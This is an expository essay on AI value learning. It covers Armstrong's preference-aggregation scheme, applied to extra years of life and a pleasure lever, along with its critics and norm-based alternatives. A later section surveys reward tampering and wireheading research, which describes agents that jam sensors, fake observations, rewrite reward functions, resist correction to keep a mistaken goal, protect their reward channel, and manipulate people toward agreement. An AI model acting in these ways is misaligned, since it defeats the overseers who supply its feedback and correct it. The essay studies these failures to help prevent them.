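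The learner then groups similar judgements and extends them. A preference for seeing one film with one friend becomes part of a broader preference about films and company, and the learner has to decide whether meeting a friend in virtual reality counts. It also puts all the preferences on a common scale where the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. Armstrong found no scale with every property he wanted, so he chose this one for convenience.

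The 2018 post combines the results with a weighted sum:

U = sum, over every statement v and every score R, of w(v) × e(v, R) × R

R is a simple score for outcomes, such as slimness. The weight w(v) measures how strongly the person holds the statement v, and e(v, R) measures how far v endorses R, from −1 to 1. Suppose "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60 and an endorsement of 1, so it adds 60 to the total weight on slimness. If "I'm not worried about my weight" has a weight of 40 and an endorsement of −1, the total falls to 20. If the second statement had a weight of 90, the total would fall to −30, but Armstrong stops at 0, because someone who doesn't care about their weight has no wish to be fat.

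Meta-preferences work similarly, but they change the weights of other wishes. For example, the meta-preference "Short-term values are less important" lowers the weight of the wish for bacon. A strong enough meta-preference can change how wishes are combined, so the formula is only a default for people who have no firm views on this.

The learner also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts no longer fit, and this rule matters for death and wireheading. Armstrong's example is a race of people bred to want to be slaves, although they don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume that the slaves are unwilling, so our intuitions about this case conflict. He doesn't object to a future just because it is very different from the present. He counts the world of *Star Trek* as familiar, because its characters face choices we understand.

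The other rule concerns preferences about one's own identity. Armstrong would accept working only on poverty, or only on preventing human extinction, if that did the most good, but he would not accept giving up reading forever because generosity always scored higher. He therefore adds up preferences about the world but combines preferences about identity with a soft minimum, which gives the most weight to the least satisfied preference.

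### Thirty more years

Armstrong expects that simply adding up a person's wishes will produce compromises, because those wishes are rarely exact opposites. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games.

The person approaching a hundred has no such outlet. Suppose medicine can offer up to 30 more years. The yearly wish to be alive scores each of them at +1, and the long view, that life should end at a hundred, scores each at −1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, all 30 years are worth

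30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +6

and with the weights reversed they are worth −6. Every year has the same value as the one before, so the learner aims for all 30 or for none. If medicine could offer a thousand years, the same weights would favour all thousand. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to reverse the decision.

Armstrong accepts that small changes in weights can greatly change outcomes, but argues that they shouldn't change how good the outcomes are. He compares someone split 45 to 55 between two moral theories with someone split evenly, and says that if one mixture isn't a disaster, the other shouldn't be either. If dying at 100 and dying at 130 are both acceptable, as they may be, the learner doesn't need precise weights. Otherwise, a 2 percent measurement error could shorten someone's life by 30 years.

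The sum behaves differently if later years count for less. If n extra years score √(30n) instead of n on the yearly wish, all 30 still score 30, but the first adds about 5.5 and the last only 0.5. The learner should then stop when the next year would add less to one part of the sum than it takes from the other.

| Weights of yearly wish and long view | Best number of extra years, plain sum | With diminishing returns | With a soft minimum |
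|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 30 | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 30 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 3.3 | 14.8 |

Now a small change in the weights moves the best age by about a year. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong expects most preferences to have diminishing returns, so that the vast resources of the future will make it easy to satisfy each one at least partly. But here the diminishing returns have to apply to the wish to live. If the objection to extra years fades with time while the wish to live stays constant, the answer is again all or nothing. In Armstrong's example the wish for another year never fades, and MacLean thinks that the desire to live doesn't either. At nearly 117, well past their limit, the person will still want another year, so a designer who adds diminishing returns to get a compromise has put a fading wish into the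 utility function that the person may not feel.

The last column uses a soft minimum of the form

−ln(0.6e^(−x) + 0.4e^(−y))

where x is the score for the yearly wish and y the score for the long view. The result stays close to whichever score is lower. To compare them, the learner has to know the point at which each wish counts as satisfied. The table assumes that this is age 130 for the yearly wish and age 100 for the long view, and that each score changes by 1 per year. The best age is then about halfway between, and the weights hardly affect it. If both points were at age 100, the learner would stop about ten weeks after the hundredth birthday. Armstrong would take these points from the person's own sense of the status quo, but someone who always wants one more year has no age at which the wish is satisfied.

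Reducing the weights of extreme situations doesn't settle the matter either. Hardly anyone has lived past 115, so the learner might halve both weights, to 0.3 and 0.2. The total would fall from +6 to +3, but the learner would still aim for 30 years. Armstrong also suggests a slight penalty for extreme situations in which preferences are ambiguous, because he thinks they are more likely to go very badly than very well. If the designer set this penalty at 0.15 per year, the total would fall to −1.5 and the person would die at a hundred.

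When someone has no settled view of how much a wish should count, *resolving human values completely and adequately* averages the weight they would give it across possible futures in which they think about it without undue influence from the learner. If the person would give the long view a weight of 10 after meeting one philosopher and 0 after meeting the other, the learner uses 5. The learner's utility function will then be wrong by the person's own standards, whichever philosopher they meet. Armstrong notes that if the person also wants to agree with the learner, the learner gains a reason to manipulate them until their weight really is 5.

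His formula also discounts future opinions. In his example the discount is 0.1% a day, so an opinion's influence halves about every two years. At that rate, the wishes a forty-year-old will have at ninety-nine count for practically nothing.

### Turning down a craving

The lever allows a matching calculation. Suppose the person's craving scores each day with the lever at +1, while their wish for an ordinary life scores it at −1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 again. Thirty days with the lever are worth +6, so the learner keeps it working. But this person also has a meta-preference, "I don't want to want the lever", with a strength of m. If the learner subtracts m from the weight of the craving, and stops at zero, the total for 30 days is

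30 × (0.6 − m − 0.4) = 6 − 30m, for m up to 0.6

The decision changes at m = 0.2. Above m = 0.6, a stronger meta-preference has no further effect, because the craving already has zero weight and can't become an aversion.

The 2018 post uses a more complicated rule, because wishes can refer to one another in circles. It orders the wishes, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the results over every possible order. This makes a large difference, because in half of the orders the craving comes before the meta-preference and keeps its full weight.

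| Strength of the meta-preference, m | 30 days with the lever, meta-preference applied first | 30 days with the lever, averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 0.1 | +3 | +4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.4 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −12 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −12 | −3 |

Under the averaging rule, a single meta-preference can remove at most half of a craving's weight. If the craving started above 0.8, the learner would keep the lever working no matter how strongly the person wanted to lose the craving. Armstrong's 2019 version avoids this by ranking meta-preferences above the wishes they refer to, which gives the results in the middle column. He leaves circular cases as an open problem.

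The learner still has to estimate m, and the 2018 post contains a worrying example of how it might. A person sees themselves as disciplined and is determined to slim, but the learner can predict that they will find slimming unpleasant, soon give up, and come to accept their weakness. It therefore gives the wish to be slim a low weight. This seems humane when the temptation is bacon. But with the lever, the same reasoning would give little weight to a resolution to stop, because the craving is likely to defeat it, and even less weight if the addiction is stronger.

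Other parts of the method work better here. To find out whether someone wants slimness for itself, the learner considers how they would react to becoming slim without the health or status they expected, and to gaining health or status without becoming slim. It could apply the same test to pressing the lever without pleasure, and to pleasure without the lever. The cocaine users who pressed for a dose they couldn't feel would presumably see no point in pressing without pleasure, so the learner could give their pressing little weight.

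### Objections to the method

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, prefers Armstrong's outline to most others but thinks it consists mainly of parts that humans designed by hand. He compares it to image recognition, where researchers spent years building systems out of features they understood, and then much larger models with hardly any such features did better. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this pattern the "bitter lesson". Steiner would first study how a learner could come to describe people the way they describe themselves. A model rewarded only for accurate prediction may describe them at a lower level, perhaps as cells, where nothing corresponds to a value. He is also wary of meta-preferences, since people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

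When his interviewer raised the bitter lesson, Armstrong replied that researchers could test an image recogniser by comparing its labels with the right ones, but a utility function has no known right answer to compare it with. Anyone who had that answer would already have solved the problem. More data therefore can't show whether his hand-made rules are too strict, and he includes them to exclude disasters such as oversimplified values. This is a good reply for the lever, since no number of presses would reveal the correct value of m. It is a weaker reply to Steiner's point about levels of description, which concerns the half of the project that Armstrong hasn't worked out.

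Armstrong himself found a fault in adding up preferences. Suppose someone prefers a film to a walk, a walk to cleaning, and a walk to paperwork, all equally strongly. If each comparison gives the winner 1 and takes 1 from the loser, the film and the walk both end with 1, even though the person prefers the film. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* concludes from a case like this that his earlier method fails. A month later, *Full toy model for preference learning* worked through the whole procedure for a simple agent and suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences. Armstrong later turned to the problem of extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which someone learned it, and he discusses this work in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

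Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, makes the more basic objection that Armstrong assumes there are no moral truths to discover, since he builds values out of whatever a person happens to prefer. If moral truths do exist and only pleasure matters, the learner would give the correct theory a small share of the world's resources, which Dai thinks would be terrible. Someone who refuses the pleasure lever would then be making a mistake, and the learner would preserve that mistake. Dai also thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences, and fears the scheme would lock in their values before anyone understood how to reason about such questions.

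Armstrong replies that moral realism, the view that such truths exist, is badly defined, but that he would add a moral theory to the method if someone produced good evidence for it. He would handle terrible meta-preferences by giving more weight to the ordinary preferences beneath them. This helps someone whose upbringing has taught them to be ashamed of every enjoyment, but it also gives more weight to the craving. With m at 0.3, the month with the lever scores −3, and halving m to reduce the influence of meta-preferences raises the score to +1.5. The learner can treat these two people differently only if it can identify which of them has the bad meta-preference.

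Dai argues this further using the example of the philosopher William MacAskill, who would want to work out his values by doing philosophy. A learner that respected this wish would also have to learn how to do philosophy. Armstrong expects his method to produce a more modest result that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc. That fits Armstrong's aim of an adequate result, but a philosopher who cares about getting the answer right may not find it adequate.

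Finally, people may reject the result just because a machine produced it. Armstrong thinks almost everyone has some wish not to be told what they want, and he knows no way to include that wish in the sum, since it counts against any answer the sum gives. For example, someone might object to being told that their preferences about death add up to −6. He suggests involving people in the process, and has wondered whether a learner with a safe result might subtly steer them towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would rebel even more. Armstrong gave the whole approach about a 10 percent chance of working and a 95 percent chance of producing ideas useful elsewhere.

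### What people would want if they knew more

A learner could work out the wishes people would have after improvement, instead of adding up the wishes they have now. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that an AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, a far more demanding version of reflective endorsement. This volition is roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in one another's company. "Extrapolated" refers to that improvement, and "coherent" to the wishes the improved people would agree on.

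This gives a plausible answer for the person who wants to be free of the lever. They wish they didn't have the craving, so the improved version wouldn't have it and would want the lever gone. The answer is less clear for someone who has never tried the lever. Knowing more might include knowing how the current feels, and a person who has felt it may no longer want what they wanted before, so the designer would have to decide whether the experience has informed that person or damaged them.

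Thoughtful people who have studied death already disagree about it, as Williams and Nagel did about whether an endless life would become boring. If their improved versions still disagreed, the learner would have no shared wish to act on and would need some other rule for a patient who was about to die.

Armstrong fears that self-improvement could go too far. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and creates a more compassionate successor, who then does the same. Eventually one successor values insects as much as people, and a later one values rocks as much as people and removes humanity to protect the mountains. Each change fulfills the previous version's wish, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the result. Similarly, someone might reasonably want to fear death a little less, but after enough rounds of improvement, a version that fears nothing might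 see no reason to go on living.

His remedy is to judge every later version by the first one's standards, so that "compassion" keeps the meaning it had for the person who wanted more of it. He also distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences no longer conflict. Someone with very simple preferences, or none, reaches it easily, so a process that aims only for consistency may discard most of what people care about. Armstrong's own method allows some idealisation. The 2018 post lets the learner consider how a person would respond to philosophical arguments, and a person's wish to follow their extrapolated volition can count as a meta-preference. Giving more weight to this idealisation makes the result tidier but increases the risk of losing something the person valued.

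Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out another gap, which is that some changes in values don't correct mistaken beliefs. People practise an art to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life, and neither the earlier nor the later self is better informed about what to want. A person who has lived happily with the lever for ten years might say their own values changed in this way.

### Leaving some comparisons open

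Every method so far assumes that a learner should end up able to rank any two outcomes. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function in this strict sense. He starts from theorems about populations. Each theorem combines several principles that most people find hard to reject, and shows that they imply a cycle of possible worlds in which every world is better than the one before. No ranking can satisfy all of these principles. Learning from people doesn't help, because their choices reflect the same principles.

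A partial ordering also lets the learner treat two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. A small bonus would settle a choice between equal outcomes. If dying at 100 and dying at 130 were equally good for someone, one excellent dinner would decide between them, but if the two are incomparable, the dinner makes no difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a richer one without political freedom.

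Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay open. If A is at most as good as B, and B is at most as good as C, then A can't be incomparable with C. He also considers a learner that gives each ranking a probability. In a circle of three worlds, every complete ranking breaks at least one principle, so the probabilities of breaking the three principles add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more.

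A partial ordering describes the person's wishes at a hundred well. The learner could rank a healthy year above a frail one, because that fits both wishes, and leave the number of years open. But it has to do something on the birthday. Eckersley suggests that a system facing such a conflict could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal. If the person has pneumonia, doing nothing means letting them die, and a random choice might too. Asking is the obvious course, but the answer may depend on how the learner asks and on whether the patient is having a bad day. The most promising option is to look for something that serves both wishes better, such as treatment that the patient can stop later.

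With probabilities, the learner could act only when one option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask. If we treat the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as probabilities and set the margin at 0.3, the learner asks about both the lever and the extra years, whereas using the plain sum it would have chosen all 30 years. But the person beside the lever gives different answers in the afternoon and evening, so somebody has to decide when the learner should ask.

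Eckersley doubts that cleverer formulas can remove the problem. He points out that a soft minimum still contains an exchange rate between the things it combines. In the case of the extra years, that rate depended on the ages at which each wish counted as satisfied.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not use preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health. A ranking of two options leaves out those reasons, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. For example, a weight of 0.4 on the wish "I don't want to live past a hundred" doesn't show whether the wish comes from a fear of frailty or a belief about the proper shape of a life.

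Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people misdescribe current training methods. When developers ask people to compare chatbot answers, they usually ask which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless. People are then judging how well the system performs a role, which reveals little about what would be best for their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing this deliberately, by aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A utility function can still suit a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

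The standard for a general assistant would be that of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person values, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't try to optimise their life. It puts their values before a passing request when the two conflict, leaves room for those values to change, and respects other people.

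This works fairly well for the person at a hundred. An assistant could explain the treatments, arrange them and respect a refusal without calculating what another year is worth. Societies already handle some deaths this way. Oregon's assisted-dying law, for example, sets conditions without assigning a value to the patient's remaining life.

The lever is a harder case. Respecting the person's choices suggests leaving it on, while respecting their values suggests reminding them of the arrangement with the neighbour. To choose, the assistant has to know whether the craving is one of the person's values or a passing request that conflicts with them, which is what the weights were supposed to determine. People could also disagree about the assistant's role, since a doctor, a friend and a bartender have different duties towards someone who wants another dose.

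Developers already write down some of these norms. In constitutional AI, a method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Under it, a model should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value.

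If the person beside the lever says "keep it running", the instruction and human agency favour obeying, and harm minimisation probably doesn't. Care could support obeying or refusing. The word "ordinarily" lets the model conclude that an instruction doesn't express what the person values, but doesn't specify when this is true of an addict's instruction. A patient who asks to stop treatment raises the same conflict. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover, so the model has to judge the trade-off that Armstrong tried to write as a sum. People can read and revise the principles, which partly addresses Dai's worry about lock-in, but they can't tell from the principles how the model will weigh them.

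Armstrong argues that such approaches need part of a utility function anyway. A rule requiring a system to have little impact on the world works only if the system can classify a nuclear war as a large impact and switching on an orange light as a small one, and physics doesn't provide that classification. People with very different values would agree about the war and the light, so a designer could specify that much without learning any individual's preferences. They would be less likely to agree on whether letting someone die at a hundred, or leaving someone at the lever, counts as harm.

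## When the learning system tampers with its own reward

The methods described so far assume that the learner's evidence about the person is genuine. But if a learner can alter its own sensors or the reward it receives, faking that evidence may be easier than helping the person.

### Six ways to raise the pressure

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong asks which kinds of cheating count as wireheading. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure.

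| What the AI does | What it takes control of | Wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | A number in its memory | Yes |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | A signal | Yes |
| Threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire | A few people's reports | Yes |
| Sets every barometer to show high pressure | The instruments | Yes |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | The air next to the instruments | Yes |
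| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | The whole atmosphere | Probably not |

On Armstrong's definition, an AI wireheads if, instead of pursuing the intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. For example, people might ask an AI to raise air pressure because they want better weather. If the AI built domes around the barometers and raised the pressure only inside them, it would be wireheading, because the barometers would still work but their readings would no longer reflect the weather outside. If it instead pumped carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, it would fail disastrously at improving the weather, but it would not be wireheading, because the pressure really would rise everywhere.

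If the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet, the AI has done what its designers asked, but no particular dome size marks the point where it stopped wireheading. A reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. The objection may mean that intermediate cases are rare, but it doesn't help classify them.

Whether behavior counts as wireheading also depends on what the designers wanted, as in Armstrong's example of the tester who presses a button. If they wanted to test barometers under high pressure, the domes would be a good way to do it. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Armstrong doesn't count this as wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of what the game offers. He thinks the same trick would come closer to wireheading in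 *SimCity*, where the score should reflect the state of a whole city.

A designer therefore can't write a general rule against wireheading without specifying the goal. In value learning, the goal is whatever the person values, which the learner doesn't yet know, so the designer has to remove the incentive to wirehead in some other way.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which goals give an ideally capable agent that incentive. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box", a program that at first changes nothing. The agent can rewrite this program as part of any action, so it can make itself observe whatever it likes.

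| Agent | What earns it a high score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward permanently to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations at once |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
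| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not use it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let p be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects to earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p)

so the agent will use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5, the agent has to be two thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it has to be about 91 percent sure. A generous designer can delay the delusion this way but can't prevent it, because the agent can explore until p is as close to 1 as it needs.

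The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing from input it made itself. But few people want an AI whose only aim is to learn, so this doesn't help designers who want an AI to do other work.

The reward-seeking agent has to fake only one number, its reward, and can still observe everything else accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they no longer observe the world accurately. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users.

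Their other result concerns a reward-seeking agent whose code the world can read and rewrite. In the special case they analyse, the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. An intact agent sets the box to show a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also how an agent would be scored if its only task were to survive. The reward-seeking agent and the survival agent behave in the same way because they have the same utility function and look equally far ahead.

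This argument assumes that the agent already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly, but they present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and give full proofs only where they can. If they are right, a wireheaded machine would be less harmless than it sounds. One of Olds's hungry rats stopped for the current and never reached its food, but this agent would watch for threats to its code. It might also become timid. In one of their examples, a certain action deletes the survival agent's code for one step. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

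### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traced the problem to utility functions that score what an agent observes. He illustrates the alternative with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, and he judges how they are from a mental model built from observations. Fake observations would do nothing for the dogs and make the model less accurate.

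Hibbard's agent likewise works in two steps. It infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then rates the states of the world in that model. He tests this on a tiny world with three switches, where the agent can see two and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. The switches follow a fixed cycle, so the agent can usually work out the answer, but the cycle has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step. The agent can also replace its view of the switches with any picture it chooses. Hibbard proves that it doesn't. If it did, it would soon lose track of the cycle, since the chance that no slip has occurred falls to about half after 69 steps.

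He offers examples but no general proof. In a world without randomness, an agent with a perfect model would gain nothing by observing, so it would have no reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. If the utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health, and it fails if it can't.

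In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the idea to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He now values his health and his wife, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in this reply. Sensors are part of the world, so an agent can value a state of the world in which its sensor is broken. Their counterexample is the utility function

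u(s) = d(v(s))

where v(s) is the reward that state s deserves and d is what the sensor does to that number on its way to the agent. If the agent jams the sensor so that it always shows 1, every state has the maximum utility. This agent has an accurate model of the world and knows perfectly well that it has jammed the sensor. It resembles a person who understands the experience machine and still wants to plug in.

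Everitt and Hutter show that an agent has no reason to tamper with its sensor if its utility function ignores the sensor's condition, and only a weak reason if the function nearly ignores it. A designer can make sure of this when writing the utility function by hand, but a learner that has to infer its utility function from evidence might settle on one that depends on the sensor's condition.

### Reward as evidence

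Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning, a version of Dewey's value learner in which the evidence is a reward. The person looks at the result of the learner's action and rewards it according to their own utility function. The learner receives this reward through a sensor it may have altered. It treats the reward it receives as evidence about which utility function the person has, and tries to do well by that function.

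The learner has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, predicts which state of the world an action will lead to and which reward the learner will see there. The second, C, gives each candidate utility function a probability of being the person's. When the learner sees a reward of 1 in some state, it discards every candidate that doesn't rate that state at exactly 1. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

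where the sum covers every state s, reward r and utility function u.

By itself, this does not change the learner's behavior. Once the learner has seen reward r, all the remaining candidates assign the state a utility of r, so the state's expected utility is also r. The sum therefore equals the expected reward, and the learner behaves just like a reward-seeking agent.

Suppose the learner can either keep a chess game level or lose it. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the person wanting it to win, which is correct, and 1/3 to the person wanting it to lose. Under both utility functions, a level game is worth 0, but a loss is worth −1 under the first and 1 under the second. The learner can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so jamming the sensor shifts the evidence towards the wish that is easier to satisfy. The learner becomes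 certain that the person wanted it to lose, and counts the loss as a utility of 1.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the actions that the learner may take. For every state that an action might lead to, B and C must give the same probability to every reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The left side is the reward the learner expects to see, and the right side is the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the person. After a lost game, C gives a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the learner has jammed the sensor, B gives a probability of 1 to a reward of 1. The two sides don't match, so the learner isn't allowed to lose the game and jam the sensor.

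The restriction works because it keeps the probability of each candidate the same, on average, after the reward as before:

Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σ C(u) × C(r | s, u) = C(u)

where both sums run over the rewards r. This is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected correctness. The learner can no longer gain by shifting the evidence, so it judges actions by its present beliefs about the person. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, a level game is worth 0, and the learner plays on. It can still learn from the rewards that arrive.

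The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or understand how the learner represents the world, because the restriction refers only to the learner's own predictions. But the restriction depends on several assumptions. B and C have to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in a realistic system. At least one action has to pass the test. The sensor also has to stay accurate unless the learner deliberately alters it, because the restriction removes the motive for tampering but doesn't rule out every fault. For instance, both candidates predict a reward of 0 in a level game, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass. Finally, the proof covers only a learner that takes one action and receives one reward.

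They tested the method on a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and the learner had ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted learner worked out C from two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate. Under most settings, it could take only actions that left the sensor alone.

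Other kinds of value learning face the same danger. A learner that infers values from a person's behaviour could alter what it sees the person do. Another weakness arises if the list of candidates includes the counterexample, which rates each state by what the sensor shows. No reward will ever count against that candidate, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this candidate might start with too low a probability to matter.

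### The message and what it reports

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent would take that candidate seriously. Cohen and Hutter explain why in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

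Everything that has happened so far is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which it is by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees and to protect the camera from anyone who might interfere.

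In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists this argument's assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at guessing where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally when it is uncertain. It must not start with a strong bias towards the box, and it must lose little by running the test. Cohen also assumes that the agent could overpower the people who tried to stop it, but he needs this only to conclude that the agent would be catastrophic.

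Cohen thinks the assumption about bias fails for a system that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a way to interfere with that computer. But a system that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the second hypothesis adds little complexity.

An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need some signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He left open whether enough of these complications could make the wrong hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider.

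For a value learner, the person takes the place of the box. The same history fits both "do what the person values" and "do what produces signs of the person's approval". A learner that treats reward purely as evidence could infer that the paper was misleading and continue to treat the box as what matters. But no observation would show that this inference was right, so the learner's behaviour depends on the probabilities its designer gave it.

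### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent can also change the rule that turns observations into reward, without touching its sensors. In practice this rule is a computer program that people often update. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on either of two tiles, which switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1.

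An ordinary agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. As a remedy, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent judge every future it imagines by its current reward function. The agent then has no special reason to prefer a future in which a rewritten function gives high rewards.

The agent's reward function may still change later, and its behaviour depends on whether it takes this into account.

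| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function it will have at the time | Sets both values to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, knowing that its later self may follow another | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as if it would keep following that one | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
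| By its beliefs about what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row has a reason to preserve a mistaken goal, and therefore a reason to preserve itself. The agent in the third row doesn't resist correction, but it may waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area and later pulling them out to make room for diamonds.

It also has no incentive to seek correction. The delivery drone that judged its plans by its current beliefs had the same fault, since it guessed an address when it should have asked. The agent in the last row does seek out the user, but only if it trusts the user's corrections. If its designer gave it the wrong model of the user, it may ignore a correction it needs. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent plans to learn what the user wants but doesn't resist if the user changes how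 it learns.

The proofs assume that nobody else can read the agent's reward function. If others could, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The proofs also assume that the reward function contains no useful information about the world. Otherwise, an agent that takes later changes into account might alter the function just to see how the user reacts.

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can cover its view with pictures of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea to address this, having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the diamonds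 instead of what its camera shows. The agent knows the pictures are fake, so it gets no reward for them.

This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90 percent confidence in one outcome and 10 percent in another as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the two numbers, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. Even if the designer solves this problem, the agent will only be faithful to its present reward function, which may still be a poor account of what the person wants.

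### Whether trained systems aim at reward

All these arguments assume an agent that chooses its actions to maximise something. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that training with rewards usually produces an agent that maximises reward. He is writing about a common family of methods in which an algorithm uses a numerical reward to adjust a network, making it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward.

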